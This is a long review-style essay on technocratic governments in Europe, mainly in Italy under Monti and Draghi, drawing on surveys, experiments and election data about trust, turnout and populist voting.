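Supply was the main constraint that spring, and deliveries were growing across the European Union, which had bought the vaccines jointly. In the same week, Germany, under a party government, gave more than a million doses in a day, more per person than Italy. By the end of 2021 about three-quarters of Italians were fully vaccinated, roughly the same share as in France and slightly more than in Germany, but less than in Spain or Portugal. All four of the other countries were led by elected party politicians.

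Draghi's boldest decision was to require workers, from October 2021, to show a certificate of vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test. Miquel Oliu-Barton and colleagues estimated in 2022 that certificates raised the share of vaccinated people by about 10 percentage points in Italy, 13 in France and 6 in Germany by the end of 2021. France's elected president, Emmanuel Macron, announced his country's certificate in July 2021, nine months before he faced re-election. This counts against the idea that only politicians who don't face voters will impose unpopular measures.

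Deaths in Italy exceeded the 2015–2019 average by about 100,000 (15.6%) in 2020 and about 63,000 (9.8%) in 2021. Vaccines explain much of the improvement and would have arrived under any prime minister. Draghi's government ran a competent vaccination campaign, but the comparison with other countries does not show that it did better than good party governments.

Portugal had one of the highest vaccination rates in Europe. Its Socialist government put a naval officer, Henrique Gouveia e Melo, in charge of distributing the vaccines. Vaccinating a population, like managing a city's treasury, is a narrow job with a visible result, and a party government can appoint a specialist to do it.

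### What experts could and could not answer

Some of the hardest decisions depended on facts that specialists were best placed to estimate and that few politicians would have worked out unaided. In March 2020, infections in much of Europe were doubling every three or four days, so waiting a week would multiply the number of infected people by three to five and could lead to many more deaths.

Even these answers were uncertain when governments most needed them. The Swedish Commission's interim report concluded that infections had probably risen much faster in March 2020 than the figures available at the time indicated. Specialists also disagreed about masks. Sweden's agency dismissed them for indoor public places, and the Commission considered this a mistake once supplies were sufficient.

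Other questions had no technical answer. As an invented example, suppose epidemiologists estimate that closing schools for eight weeks would prevent 500 deaths, mostly among old people, and that a million children would lose eight weeks of teaching. That is 16,000 weeks of lost schooling for each death prevented. If the closure could prevent anywhere from 100 to 1,000 deaths, the figure would be between 8,000 and 80,000 weeks. Better research could narrow that range, but it could not settle how many weeks of schooling a life is worth, or whether it matters that children would lose schooling mainly to protect old people.

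Experts who advise on such questions may also overlook people unlike themselves. The Swedish Commission found that the measures often suited educated, middle-class people, who could work from home and avoid public transport. Bus drivers, care workers and families in crowded flats could not follow the same advice, and disadvantaged groups suffered more illness and death. Vandamme sees the same danger in a council of experts. However, ministers also approved the measures, so elections did not prevent the mistake.

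### Trust during and after the pandemic

Trust in governments rose early in the pandemic, as it often does when a country is under threat. Using a European survey, Poma and Pistoresi (2022) found in *Satisfaction with democracy in Europe* that the rise lasted only from the spring to the summer of 2020. Trust in national and European institutions then fell until the spring of 2021. People in financial difficulty lost more of their satisfaction with democracy if they thought public support was inadequate or unfair.

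According to LSHTM's *European governments struggled to manage pandemic well, finds 3-country study* (2021), unexplained decisions and mixed messages fed distrust in Germany, Sweden and Britain, three countries that used their experts very differently. Grogan argues that expert advice can raise democratic concerns when committees meet in private and governments do not publish their reasons.

Britain provides unusually clear evidence of how rule-breaking by officials affects trust. In May 2020 newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, had driven across England during the lockdown. Daisy Fancourt and colleagues at University College London surveyed people throughout the lockdown and found that confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic then fell sharply in England, but not in Scotland and Wales, where people were asked about their own governments. All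 three nations were facing the same epidemic, so the scandal is the most likely cause. People were reacting to what they saw as unfairness, which technical skill could not have fixed.

Trust in scientists followed a different course. In the Wellcome Global Monitor, an international survey, the share of people who trusted scientists a lot rose from 34% in 2018 to 43% in 2020. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found that the share with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in the autumn of 2023. It then rose slightly, to 76% in October 2024 and 77% a year later.

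Most of the decline in Americans' confidence in scientists was among Republicans. Between April 2020 and October 2024, the share expressing confidence fell from 85% to 66% among Republicans, but only from 91% to 88% among Democrats. Scientists had become associated with disputed policies, and many people seem to have judged them as they would judge politicians.

Even so, scientists remain far more trusted than governments. In the OECD's 2023 survey of 30 countries, 39% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government and 44% had little or none. The two groups were about the same size in its 2021 survey, which covered fewer countries.

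## Surveys and experiments on what citizens want from experts

People can trust scientists much more than governments and still not want scientists to govern them. Researchers have studied this with direct survey questions and with experiments in which people choose between ministers, judge proposals or say who should make a decision.

### How many people want experts to decide

The best-known question comes from the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries. Interviewers ask whether it would be good to have "experts, not government, make decisions" according to what the experts think is best for the country. Vittori, Rojon and colleagues (2023) report in *Technocracy above partisanship?* that in 20 of 26 European countries, more than half of respondents thought this was a good or very good idea.

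| Share in favour | Countries |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | Greece (23%), Norway (32%), Sweden (38%), Spain (47%), Switzerland (49%) |
| 50% to 63% | Lithuania, France, Netherlands, Latvia, Germany, Estonia, Cyprus, Finland, Croatia, Andorra |
| Above 70% | Bulgaria (71%), Romania (74%), Slovenia (79%), North Macedonia (80%), Serbia and Czech Republic (82%), Poland (83%), Hungary (84%), Slovakia (85%), Montenegro and Albania (89%) |

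The figures draw on five rounds of the survey, the oldest from the 1990s, so they are a better guide to lasting differences between countries than to opinion today. A yes is also hard to interpret because the question does not mention elections or specify who would choose the experts. It compares experts with "government", which many people probably take to mean the politicians then in office.

Stricter questions give a much lower figure and a different ranking. *The ideological profile of the technocratic citizen* (Bertsou, Caramani and Koedam, 2024) surveyed about 1,000 people in each of nine Western democracies in December 2020. It used a statistical method to group respondents with similar patterns of answers to questions about expertise, elites, politicians and the will of the people. People in the technocratic group valued expertise, thought party politics harmed the common good and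 accepted that a capable elite should lead.

Only 16% of respondents belonged to this group. The share was lowest in the United States, at 12%, and highest in Greece and Italy, at 23% each, although Greeks were the least enthusiastic Europeans in the World Values Survey. Another 15% were committed to party democracy, 14% were populists, and the remaining 54% gave middling or inconsistent answers. Many people who say yes to the standard question therefore probably like the idea of experts making decisions but have no settled objection to party government.

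### Who says yes

Bertsou and Pastorella (2016), in *Technocratic attitudes*, made the first comparison of public attitudes to expert rule across Europe, using data from before the euro crisis. People were more likely to favour expert rule if they doubted the merits of democracy. Distrust of their own parliament, government and parties also made them more likely to favour it, whatever they thought of democracy in general.

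Support was higher in countries with a history of one-party rule, which may have made people distrust parties in general. The World Values Survey figures fit this explanation fairly well. All eleven countries where support was above 70% were once communist, but so were Croatia and the Baltic states, where support was close to the level in France and Germany.

In *Who wants technocrats?*, Chiru and Enyedi (2022) report a 2017 survey of 10,719 people in nine countries in Europe and Latin America. They asked whether non-political experts should replace politicians as ministers and whether people with specialised knowledge should make political decisions. Support was strongest among people who felt unable to influence politics (low political efficacy) and people with authoritarian values. People who saw corruption as one of their country's biggest problems were also more supportive, but this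 association was weaker.

Alienation does not fully explain support for technocrats. People who were active in civic life viewed technocrats more favourably than others did. In some analyses, people who were satisfied with democracy did too, although Chiru and Enyedi had expected the opposite. Their respondents answered online and were younger and better educated than the population, so the study may have missed some of the least engaged citizens.

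Chiru and Enyedi found more support for technocrats in countries that had often had technocratic cabinets, while Bertsou and Pastorella did not. Nine countries are too few to settle this, and causation could run either way, since parties may be more willing to appoint experts where voters already like the idea.

In countries where parties turn to technocrats, many citizens already distrust the parties, and these citizens are the most open to government by someone else. An expert cabinet may begin with goodwill from people who would give a new party government little. Any early rise in trust is therefore hard to interpret, because it may reflect relief that the politicians have left more than confidence in the experts.

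### What supporters of expert rule want from the state

Bertsou and colleagues found that people with technocratic views were further left on economics than supporters of party democracy. The researchers had expected them to favour free markets, as the best-known technocratic institutions have done in recent decades. On a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean less support for redistribution and public services, the technocratic group averaged 2.8, supporters of party democracy 3.7 and populists 2.4. Even in Greece and Italy, people with left-wing economic views were more likely to be in the technocratic group than among the supporters of party democracy.

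On a second scale, covering immigration, marriage, and law and order, the technocratic group scored 4.4, close to supporters of party democracy (4.1) and well below the more conservative populists (5.6). When respondents placed themselves between left and right, the technocratic group answered much like supporters of party democracy, and populists were more likely to choose the extremes.

These citizens would probably dislike much of what technocrats have done in office. Technocratic finance ministers have tended to cut social spending, and Monti's best-known law cut pensions. Somebody who wants an expert to protect hospitals from short-sighted politicians may get one whom the parties appointed to reduce the deficit. General support for experts therefore does not reliably predict how people will react to a particular expert's budget.

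Some voters may instead favour experts because they fear populists. In *The Technocratic Counter-Reaction*, Zenklusen proposes that when a populist party grows, mainstream voters who dislike its supporters come to see expert government as protection. The study tests this by following the same Spaniards while the radical-right party Vox rose from nothing to 15% of the vote in 2018 and 2019, and by surveying 1,500 people in each of Spain, the Netherlands and Germany. The idea is still a hypothesis. If it is right, experts draw support both from people who distrust the political system and from people who want to defend it, and one cabinet would find it hard to satisfy both groups.

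### Choosing between invented ministers

Technocrats usually differ from party ministers in knowledge, independence and career together, so opinion surveys cannot show which of these differences matters to people. Conjoint experiments can separate the traits. Researchers invent ministers, give each a random combination of traits and ask respondents to choose between two at a time. Suppose respondents choose ministers with a relevant degree 60% of the time and those without one 40% of the time. Because researchers assigned the degree at random, the other traits balance out, and the degree accounts for the 20-point difference.

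In *The Lure of Technocrats*, Panel, Paulis and colleagues (2023) used this method in six European countries to measure public support for ministers who had never held elected office or belonged to a party, and to identify what drives that support.

In a Spanish experiment, Lavezzolo, Ramiro and Fernández-Vázquez (2020, *The Will for Reason*) asked people to choose an economy minister. Participants valued expertise above any other trait, but they also strongly preferred candidates from their own party. Every candidate belonged to one of Spain's main parties, so the experiment shows that voters like technopols (experts with a party affiliation), but not whether they would prefer an expert without one.

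The 14-country study by Vittori and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of independence by holding expertise constant. In 2021 and 2022 they asked more than 20,000 people to rate two possible health ministers from 0 to 10. Both were 45 years old, had studied medicine and had worked in paediatrics for several years. One had also been a member of parliament since 2010. Respondents rated the pair twice, first imagining that their favourite party was making the appointment, then that their least favourite party was.

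| Party appointing the minister | Doctor with no party | Doctor who is also an MP |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent's favourite party | 6.89 | 6.47 |
| Respondent's least-liked party | 5.56 | 4.46 |

People preferred the doctor with no party to the MP, by about 0.4 points when their favourite party was choosing and 1.1 points when the party they liked least was choosing. The researchers had expected them to prefer the MP when their own party was choosing. The preference for the non-partisan doctor was stronger among people with low trust in institutions and people with populist attitudes.

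The appointing party still mattered more than the candidate's independence. An MP from the favourite party scored 2 points higher than an MP from the least-liked party. When the same parties each appointed a doctor without a party, the gap was 1.3 points, so choosing a non-partisan expert narrowed it by about a third. People also preferred a politician from their own party to an independent doctor chosen by the party they disliked.

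Strong party supporters cared less about independence. According to the study's estimates, the preference for the independent doctor was about 0.44 points smaller among people who rated their favourite party 90 out of 100 for sympathy than among those who rated it 50, a difference roughly as large as the doctor's average advantage. In Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Dutch-speaking Belgium, where trust in parties is relatively high, people had no preference between the two candidates when their favourite party was choosing. The preference for the independent doctor was strongest in Southern and Eastern Europe, where technocratic ministers are also most common.

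Respondents may not have seen the two candidates as equally expert. Someone who was 45 in 2021 and had sat in parliament since 2010 would have become an MP at about 34 and had probably spent much less time treating patients, so some respondents may have preferred the other candidate for being a practising doctor. The survey also took place during the pandemic and covered only one ministry, so the result may not apply to a finance minister in a debt crisis.

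### Real ministers and party leaders in Italy

Under Draghi's government, researchers could name real people as the proposers of new laws, because either a technocratic minister or the leader of one of the many parties supporting the government could plausibly have proposed one. In the summer of 2021, Vittori, Paulis and colleagues showed 5,003 Italians five proposals similar to ones then under discussion (*Do technocrats boost the acceptance of policy proposals among the citizenry?*, 2023).

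Respondents read proposals, each randomly attributed to either a technocratic minister or the leader of a party in the coalition. The technocrats were Vittorio Colao, the innovation minister and a former head of Vodafone; Daniele Franco, the finance minister; and Marta Cartabia, the justice minister and a former constitutional judge. The party leader was from a right-wing party for right-wing proposals, and from the Democratic Party or the Five Star Movement for left-wing ones. Respondents then rated their agreement with each proposal from 0 to 10.

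| Proposal | Average support if a technocrat proposed it | Average support if a party leader proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Less bureaucracy and better online public services | 8.0 | 6.9 to 7.5 |
| Lower taxes for the self-employed | 6.6 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| Higher wealth tax on the richest 7% | 6.8 | 6.3 to 6.4 |
| Tighter entry rules for asylum seekers | 6.1 | 5.5 to 5.9 |
| Easier citizenship for immigrants' children born in Italy | 6.0 | 5.7 to 5.8 |

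Support was higher for the technocrat's version of every proposal. After adjusting for age, education, political views and other differences, the average effect was 0.5 points, with a margin of error of about 0.1. The effect seemed larger for the two economic proposals than for the two on immigration and citizenship, and larger for online services than for the divisive topics, but both differences could be due to chance.

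The effect depended much more on whether respondents were inclined to dislike the proposal. On right-wing proposals, the technocrat's advantage was largest among people on the left and shrank by 0.23 points with each step to the right on the left–right scale. On left-wing proposals it grew by 0.14 points with each step to the right. The study's estimates imply these effects for a person at 2 on the scale, well to the left, and a person at 8, well to the right:

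| Effect of a technocrat's name on support | Left-wing proposal | Right-wing proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Person on the left (2) | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Person on the right (8) | +0.8 | −0.1 |

People who disagreed with a proposal opposed it less when it was attributed to a technocrat, while those who already agreed did not care who had made it. Parties that ask an outsider to carry out an unpopular policy would hope for this effect. Unlike in the 14-country study, trust in politicians made no difference, perhaps because parties that attract distrustful voters also supported Draghi.

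The softening has two possible explanations. Left-wing Italians may have liked a tax cut more because an expert supported it, or they may have liked it less when they read a right-wing leader's name. The experiment cannot show which is right, because every proposal respondents saw had a name on it. It also compared technocrats with party leaders, who tend to be more divisive than ordinary party ministers. If the second explanation is right, a little-known politician might have done as well as Cartabia or Franco.

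None of the proposals would have hurt most households. The researchers did not test a wage freeze, deep benefit cuts or a new tax on everybody, and they say it is unclear whether a technocrat's name would help with those. The result is therefore weak evidence of how voters react to pension cuts like Monti's.

### Reputations and records

The ministers in these experiments are invented and have no record in office, and respondents judge them within minutes of reading a few lines. The experiments therefore don't measure how people react when a minister makes mistakes. Roman Prymula, an epidemiologist, would have rated very well in the 14-country study, but he lasted only weeks as Czech health minister.

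Real policies also attract opponents. People who accept a technocrat's proposal in a survey have not yet heard unions, newspapers and opposition parties attack it for months. After those attacks, the technocrat may seem as partisan as anyone else. Roughly the same thing happened to American scientists among Republicans during the pandemic. The experiments measure an expert's initial goodwill with the public, but surveys taken while technocrats were governing are a better guide to how long it lasts.

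The experiments also left party government in place. A party chose the health minister, and an elected parliament supported the Draghi cabinet. A person could prefer the independent doctor and give Franco's tax plan an extra point, yet still be appalled at the idea of cancelling an election.

### Drafting policies and making the final decision

People may welcome a technocrat in one role in making a law but not in another. Bertsou, in *Bring in the Experts?*, separated these roles in a 2017 conjoint experiment with 7,357 people in France, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Romania. Each respondent chose between two ways of making policy on one issue, such as climate change or taxes and pensions. The experiment randomly varied who would design the policy, take the final decision and carry it out.

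People were 9 percentage points more likely to choose a process if independent experts rather than the national government designed the policy, and 9 points more likely if experts rather than a committee of parliamentarians carried it out. For the final decision, replacing a vote in parliament with a decision by experts made no significant difference, while replacing it with a referendum made people about 5 points more likely to choose the process.

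In six of the seven countries, people were indifferent between parliament and experts having the last word. Only Poles clearly preferred parliament, by 8 points. This indifference contrasts with the enthusiasm for experts in the standard survey. In Romania, 74% of people told the World Values Survey that experts rather than government should decide, yet Romanians in this experiment showed no preference for letting experts take the decision.

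Climate change was the exception. People were 18 points more likely to choose a process in which experts designed climate policy, and the effect was the same when experts carried it out. They also preferred experts to parliament for the final decision by 7.5 points, about the same margin by which they preferred a referendum to parliament. Having experts design economic policy made people only 5 points more likely to choose a process. A debt crisis raises many technical questions, but voters seem to see taxes and pensions as matters for politicians much more than they do carbon emissions.

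Respondents preferred both national politicians and independent experts to European Union institutions for designing policies and making decisions, although critics often describe the EU as a technocracy. People may therefore react differently to an independent economist than to one they associate with Brussels or Frankfurt, which matters for leaders such as Monti and Papademos.

In *Beyond parliamentarism*, Vittori, Rojon and Pilet (2024) also looked at consultation. In August 2021 they asked 5,008 Italians to imagine that the country had adopted an inheritance tax. In the twelve versions of the scenario, parliament, the voters or a technocratic government made the decision, either alone or after consulting others. About 400 people read each version and rated how acceptable the process was. The researchers had already asked participants about a similar tax, so they could compare people who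 would probably welcome the decision with people who would not.

Referendums were the most popular way to decide on the tax. A technocratic government deciding alone was no more acceptable overall than parliament deciding alone, and supporters of the tax found it less acceptable. Opponents of the tax found parliament's decision more acceptable if it had consulted experts first, and rated it about as highly as supporters who had read that parliament decided alone. Consulting citizens before the vote in parliament had no such effect.

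Opinions of the tax itself still mattered more than the process, as did opinions of legalising soft drugs in a second version of the experiment. Everyone the decision-makers consulted also agreed with them, whereas in a real crisis experts often disagree with each other, and ministers sometimes reject their advice, as Johnson did in September 2020. An expert committee that parliament has ignored might make a decision less acceptable than having no committee.

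The two experiments fit with what people say in longer discussions. Guasti and Buštíková summarise a Spanish study by Ernesto Ganuza and Joan Font, who combined a survey with group discussions. Most participants were frustrated with the parties and liked the general idea of involving experts in politics, but they leaned towards an advisory role for them and still supported representative democracy.

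A technocratic cabinet can come close to this preference, since its ministers draft laws and an elected parliament votes on them. How close depends on whether parliament has a real choice. In 2012, Italian parties could force Monti to rewrite his labour reform, but when Greek parties voted that February on the demands of Greece's lenders, they could refuse only by risking a default.

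## Trust, turnout and the populist vote after technocratic governments

An opinion survey was under way in Italy when Monti replaced Silvio Berlusconi in November 2011. *Technocracy, Trust and Democracy* (Merler, 2019) uses this as a natural experiment, comparing people interviewed before and after the change. The timing of the change had nothing to do with who was interviewed on which day, so the two groups should be similar except that the later one knew about the new government. The later group was more satisfied with democracy and more optimistic about the economy.

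Merler expected that the effect could go either way, because citizens lose some say under unelected experts but may expect better results. In the first days, the hope of better results seems to have outweighed the loss of say.

It is hard to tell how much of this goodwill was for Monti and how much was relief that Berlusconi had gone. Manchin (2011), in *Two-Thirds of Italians Disapprove of Their Leadership*, reports that disapproval of the country's leaders had reached a record 66% that March, and that 61% of Italians disapproved of Berlusconi. An elected successor might have had a similar welcome.

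An analysis of consumer surveys for the economics site VoxEU suggests that Italian households felt relief in November 2011, when they were unusually optimistic, mainly about the future and the economy in general. Interviewers make their calls in the first ten working days of each month, so they had finished most of them before Monti presented his cabinet on 16 November. Household mood did not change when Monti resigned in December 2012.

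### Approval in office

According to Culpepper, approval of Monti's government fell by 16 points between November and December 2011, the month of the Save Italy decree. Later figures for Monti come from the polling firm SWG and those for Draghi from Morning Consult, so the levels are only roughly comparable.

| Prime minister | Date | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Monti | November 2011 | 71% |
| Monti | June 2012 | 33% |
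| Monti | November 2012 | 36% |
| Monti | December 2012 | 35% |
| Draghi | June–July 2021 | 67% |
| Draghi | Around the end of June 2022 | 48% |

Monti lost more than half his support in seven months and then kept the rest. In the June poll reported by IOL, three-quarters of Italians said the government was not very effective or not effective at all. FIRSTonline reported that by December centre-right voters had withdrawn their trust, while centre-left voters had largely kept theirs. SWG's chairman thought 36% support was high for a prime minister who had imposed such measures, but only 22% of Italians wanted him to continue after the election, according to RTÉ's *62% of Italians do not want second Monti government*.

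Any government that cuts its deficit tends to lose popularity. The economists Philipp Heimberger and Anna Matzner studied 17 rich democracies between 1980 and 2020 (summarised in *Austerity Erodes The Governments That Impose It*, Social Europe, 2026). Tax rises and spending cuts worth 1% of GDP reduced approval by about 1.6 points within a year, mostly because they reduced growth and employment. The drop was about 2.1 points in a downturn and close to zero in an upswing.

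At that rate, Monti should have lost between 6 and 10 points over Italy's 2011 budget packages, which were worth 3% to 4.7% of GDP, but he lost about 36. The usual effect of austerity cannot account for the whole fall, but this doesn't mean that Italians punished him for being unelected. Much of the 71% was probably early goodwill that no government could have kept, and the estimate is an average over countries whose crises were mostly milder.

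Draghi's approval also declined, but much more slowly. Gallup's *Election Will Test Italians' Cautious Optimism* (2022) put it at 65% shortly before his government collapsed, the highest Gallup had recorded for an Italian prime minister. Morning Consult's figure for roughly the same time was 17 points lower, so estimates of his approval depend heavily on the pollster. In Gallup's surveys, confidence in the national government rose from 22% in 2019 to 41% in 2022, about the same as the 40% recorded in 2009 under Berlusconi. After Draghi resigned, Decode39's *How did Italians react to Draghi's fall?* reported an SWG poll in which 51% of Italians said ending his government was wrong and avoidable.

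The European money Draghi had to spend probably explains more of the contrast than any difference between the two men, both unelected economists with international careers.

Ratings from two countries or two leaders cannot establish a general rule. *To Appoint or Not to Appoint Technocrat Ministers?*, by Bohigues and Rodríguez Teruel, relates approval ratings in more than 20 European countries between 1994 and 2024 to the number of ministers from outside the governing parties, but its abstract gives no result. In *Exploring the Impact of the Technocratic Experience on Citizens' Political Trust*, Pastorella uses the EU's Eurobarometer surveys to examine trust under the technocratic governments of the financial crisis, and again concludes that such governments are a symptom of democratic decline rather than its cause.

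### The elections of 2012, 2013 and 2022

Greece voted twice in 2012 because no party could form a government after the first election, on 6 May. Papademos was still in office for that vote, and Pikrammenos's caretaker cabinet was in office for the second, on 17 June.

| Greece | October 2009 | May 2012 | June 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 70.9% | 65.1% | 62.5% |
| *Backed Papademos* | | | |
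| PASOK (socialists) | 43.9% | 13.2% | 12.3% |
| New Democracy (conservatives) | 33.5% | 18.9% | 29.7% |
| LAOS (far right), until February 2012 | 5.6% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| *Opposed Papademos* | | | |
| Syriza (radical left) | 4.6% | 16.8% | 26.9% |
| Independent Greeks (populist right) | – | 10.6% | 7.5% |
| Golden Dawn (neo-Nazi) | 0.3% | 7.0% | 6.9% |

The two main parties' combined share fell from 77% to 32% in May, and most of the gains went to parties that had opposed the government. LAOS, a populist party that joined the coalition, lost half its vote and all its seats despite leaving early, while populists who had stayed outside did well. However, PASOK had been imposing cuts for eighteen months before Papademos took office, so much of the anger predated his government.

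Italians voted in February 2013. The Five Star Movement, which the comedian Beppe Grillo had founded in 2009, won 25.6% in its first national election. In *La perdita di consenso dei partiti italiani*, Maggini (2013) compares this result with the losses of the two main parties. Monti led a centrist coalition that won 10.6% (VareseNews, *Senato senza maggioranza, Grillo primo partito alla Camera*, 2013). About a third of Italians had still approved of him two months earlier, so most of those people voted for someone else. Culpepper notes that the only voters who chose his list in large numbers were Italians living abroad.

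Opposing Monti in parliament was not enough to win votes. The Northern League, his main opponent there, lost more than 1.6 million votes compared with 2008, according to an analysis by Regione Toscana, the Tuscan regional government. The League had governed with Berlusconi until he left office, and a scandal over its party funds broke in 2012. Five Star had never sat in the national parliament, so it had no record there for voters to blame.

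Voters also blamed the parties that backed Monti. Support for these parties fell from 63% to 50.5% by June 2012, according to polls reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Italy's modern-day conqueror falters under weight of eurozone crisis*. They had won about 76% of the vote in 2008 and won about 49% in 2013, so roughly half of their losses seem to have come before the experts took over.

In 2022 Brothers of Italy, the party outside the majority, rose from 4% of the vote to 26%. The party has its roots in post-fascism, and its leader, Giorgia Meloni, became prime minister.

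| Italy | 2008 | 2013 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government before the election | Party | Monti | Party | Draghi |
| Turnout | 80.5% | 75.2% | 72.9% | 63.9% |
| Five Star Movement | – | 26% | 33% | 15% |
| League | 8% | 4% | 17% | 9% |
| Brothers of Italy | – | 2% | 4% | 26% |
| These three parties together | 8% | 32% | 54% | 50% |

The three parties' combined share rose by 24 points in the election after Monti's government and by another 22 after five years of party government, then fell by 4 after Draghi's. Russo, Sandri and Seddone (2023), in *Italy*, find that Brothers of Italy gained mainly from its own allies, the League and Berlusconi's Forza Italia. Draghi's popularity did not transfer to the parties that had supported him, although the Democratic Party, which campaigned on continuing his work, held its share at 19%.

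### Turnout

Italian turnout fell by 5 percentage points in the election after Monti's government and by 9 in the election after Draghi's. Istituto Ixè's *Elezioni Politiche 25 settembre 2022* (2022) gives the official figures for every general election since 1992, a period that also includes the technocrat prime ministers of the 1990s, Carlo Azeglio Ciampi and Lamberto Dini. Turnout fell by an average of 4.7 points in the four elections that followed a technocrat's government, compared with 1.2 in the other four.

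That comparison suffers from the selection problem. Italy turned to technocrats after the "clean hands" scandal, in the euro crisis and in the pandemic, and disgusted or impoverished voters might have stayed at home anyway. The 2022 election was also Italy's first in September, and polls had made its result look certain, which usually lowers turnout. Maddaloni (2026), in *Disillusioning democracy*, adds that turnout has been falling in every type of Italian election, including those that do not choose a national government.

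Angelucci, Emanuele and Improta (2025), in *The consequences of technocracy on electoral participation*, ran what they believe is the first systematic test, using 371 general elections in 20 West European countries from the end of the Second World War to 2022. For each election, they calculated the share of ministries, including the post of prime minister, held by people without a party in the last cabinet before the vote. The average was 7%. They counted any minister without a party as a technocrat, expert or not.

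Angelucci and colleagues reason that people vote partly because they think it affects policy. If parties hand ministries to people whom voters cannot reward or punish, voting seems less worthwhile. They therefore expected turnout to fall as the share of technocrats rose, and to fall more in recent decades, when markets and European rules have left parties fewer choices.

The statistical model controls for other influences on turnout, including compulsory voting, the electoral system, the number of parties, economic growth, corruption, bailouts and the general decline over time. Turnout was an estimated 3.4 percentage points lower after an all-technocrat cabinet than after one with no technocrats, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Adding country fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between countries, reduced the estimate to 2.7 points, with a margin of about 2.4.

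One fully technocratic cabinet is associated with a 3.4-point fall in turnout, or 1.7 million people in a country with 50 million voters. That is about as large as 17 years of the general decline in turnout, which was about 0.2 points a year. Compulsory voting raised turnout by about 11 points in the model without fixed effects.

Few cabinets consist entirely of technocrats, though. The effect is proportional to their share in this model, so the usual case is much less dramatic:

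| Share of ministries held by technocrats | Estimated fall in turnout | Estimate with country fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (average in the study) | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 14% (about the European average in the 2010s) | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| 37.5% (Draghi) | 1.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 100% (Monti) | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |

On these figures, a cabinet with 14% technocrats lowers turnout by only about half a percentage point. Technocrats would account for about two-thirds of the fall in Italy's turnout in 2013, but about a seventh of the fall in 2022.

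The estimates are averages over more than 75 years, and the effect was not constant. Angelucci and colleagues found no effect in the first decades after the war. It became statistically detectable in the late 1980s and was largest after the financial crisis of 2008, so a full technocratic cabinet today might reduce turnout by more than 3.4 points. They take the timing as support for their theory, but it would also fit if distrust of parties grew from the 1980s onwards and caused both the lower turnout and the appointments.

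The result held when the analysis used the average share of technocrats over the whole parliament, considered only whether the prime minister was a technocrat, allowed each country its own trend, or used changes in turnout instead of levels. It is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of measurement or from unrelated trends that happen to coincide.

They do less to solve the selection problem. Emanuele and Improta had themselves found that parties appoint more technocrats when voters are volatile, but the turnout model does not control for volatility. If voters who are abandoning their old parties first switch and then stop voting, the model would wrongly attribute some of the fall in turnout to technocrats. The model does control for bailouts, but only about five of the 371 elections took place under one, too few to reliably separate the effect of bailouts from that of the experts who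 came with them.

The data also include very few fully technocratic cabinets, so the 3.4-point figure depends on the assumption that each additional technocrat has the same effect. The last cabinet before an election can also be a caretaker, like Pikrammenos's one-month cabinet, which probably did not discourage many Greeks from voting in June 2012.

Spain offers a rough comparison, because it went through the euro crisis under elected governments. Turnout there was about 69% in 2011 and 70% in 2015, while it fell in Greece and Italy. This fits the study's conclusion, but Spain's turnout has long fluctuated without a trend, and Italy's has been declining since the late 1970s.

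### Whether technocrats cause a populist backlash

No study isolates the effect of technocrats on the populist vote. The claim that they cause a backlash rests on the sequence of events in a few countries, above all Italy in 2013. Five Star was polling below 10% when Monti took office, reached 19% by December 2012 and won a quarter of the vote two months later, after campaigning against both his record and the established parties. The timing suggests a backlash, but several other things happened in the same fifteen months that could also have contributed.

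In *Going to Extremes*, Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch (2016) examined more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies from 1870 to 2014. After a financial crisis, the far-right vote share rose by about 30% on average, for example from 10% to 13%. Ordinary recessions had no such effect. Party governments were in power for nearly all of this period.

The result fits Golden Dawn better than Five Star, which mixed left-wing and right-wing positions. A 30% rise is also far too small to explain either party's gains. But the study shows that extremists gain after financial crises even without a technocratic government, so the gains in Greece and Italy are not in themselves evidence against technocratic governments.

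Austerity increases the populist vote under other kinds of government too. In *Austerity, Economic Vulnerability, and Populism*, Baccini and Sattler (2020) used district election results and data on individual voters in Western countries since the early 1990s. They compared how votes changed in places with many low-skilled or manufacturing workers and in less vulnerable places, and found that austerity increased support for economically nationalist parties in the vulnerable ones. A review of this research, *Austerity and Populism* (2026), concludes that governments can often make cuts and stay in office, especially if they won by a large margin, but that vulnerable voters move towards parties outside the mainstream.

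Foster and Frieden's *Compensation, austerity and populism* (2026) analysed 134 national elections in 16 West European countries from 1990 to 2021. Populist parties did worse where governments spent more on unemployment insurance and on helping people back to work, even after allowing for unemployment, growth, immigration and industrial decline. King's College London's *Could better welfare support curb rise of populism?* (2026) reports that cuts to unemployment protection were associated with higher populist votes, particularly among trade union members and the long-term unemployed. Foster and Frieden caution that welfare policy cannot eliminate populism, which also has cultural causes and has grown in nearly every rich country.

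There is some evidence that spending can reverse the effect. Bordignon and Colussi (2026), in *Populism in the Italian Municipal Elections*, cite research on Italy's 2020 local elections that found that emergency support for people who had lost income in the pandemic reduced the populist vote.

Austerity is a rival explanation for the populist vote, but technocrats may be responsible for some of the austerity. Suppose an elected government's cuts would have added 3 points to the populist vote, and a technocratic government's deeper cuts add 5. The technocrats then account for 2 of the 5 points. If they only carry out what lenders would have demanded of any government, they account for none. Finance ministers without a party do seem to cut social spending more, but nobody can say how much further Monti went than an elected prime minister would have gone in the same month.

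Italy's populist parties were already rising before the technocrats took office. Five Star was two years old when Monti became prime minister, and its candidate had won about 7% in Emilia-Romagna in 2010. Bordignon and Colussi trace its success to much older problems, including real wages that grew by only 1% between 1990 and 2023 and the collapse of the old parties after the scandals of the early 1990s. Five Star was even stronger in 2018, after five years of party government. Brothers of Italy was at about 16% in the polls when Draghi was appointed, so more than half of its rise from 4% to 26% had already happened. Causation can also run the other way, since populist parties in office appoint more technocrats than other parties do.

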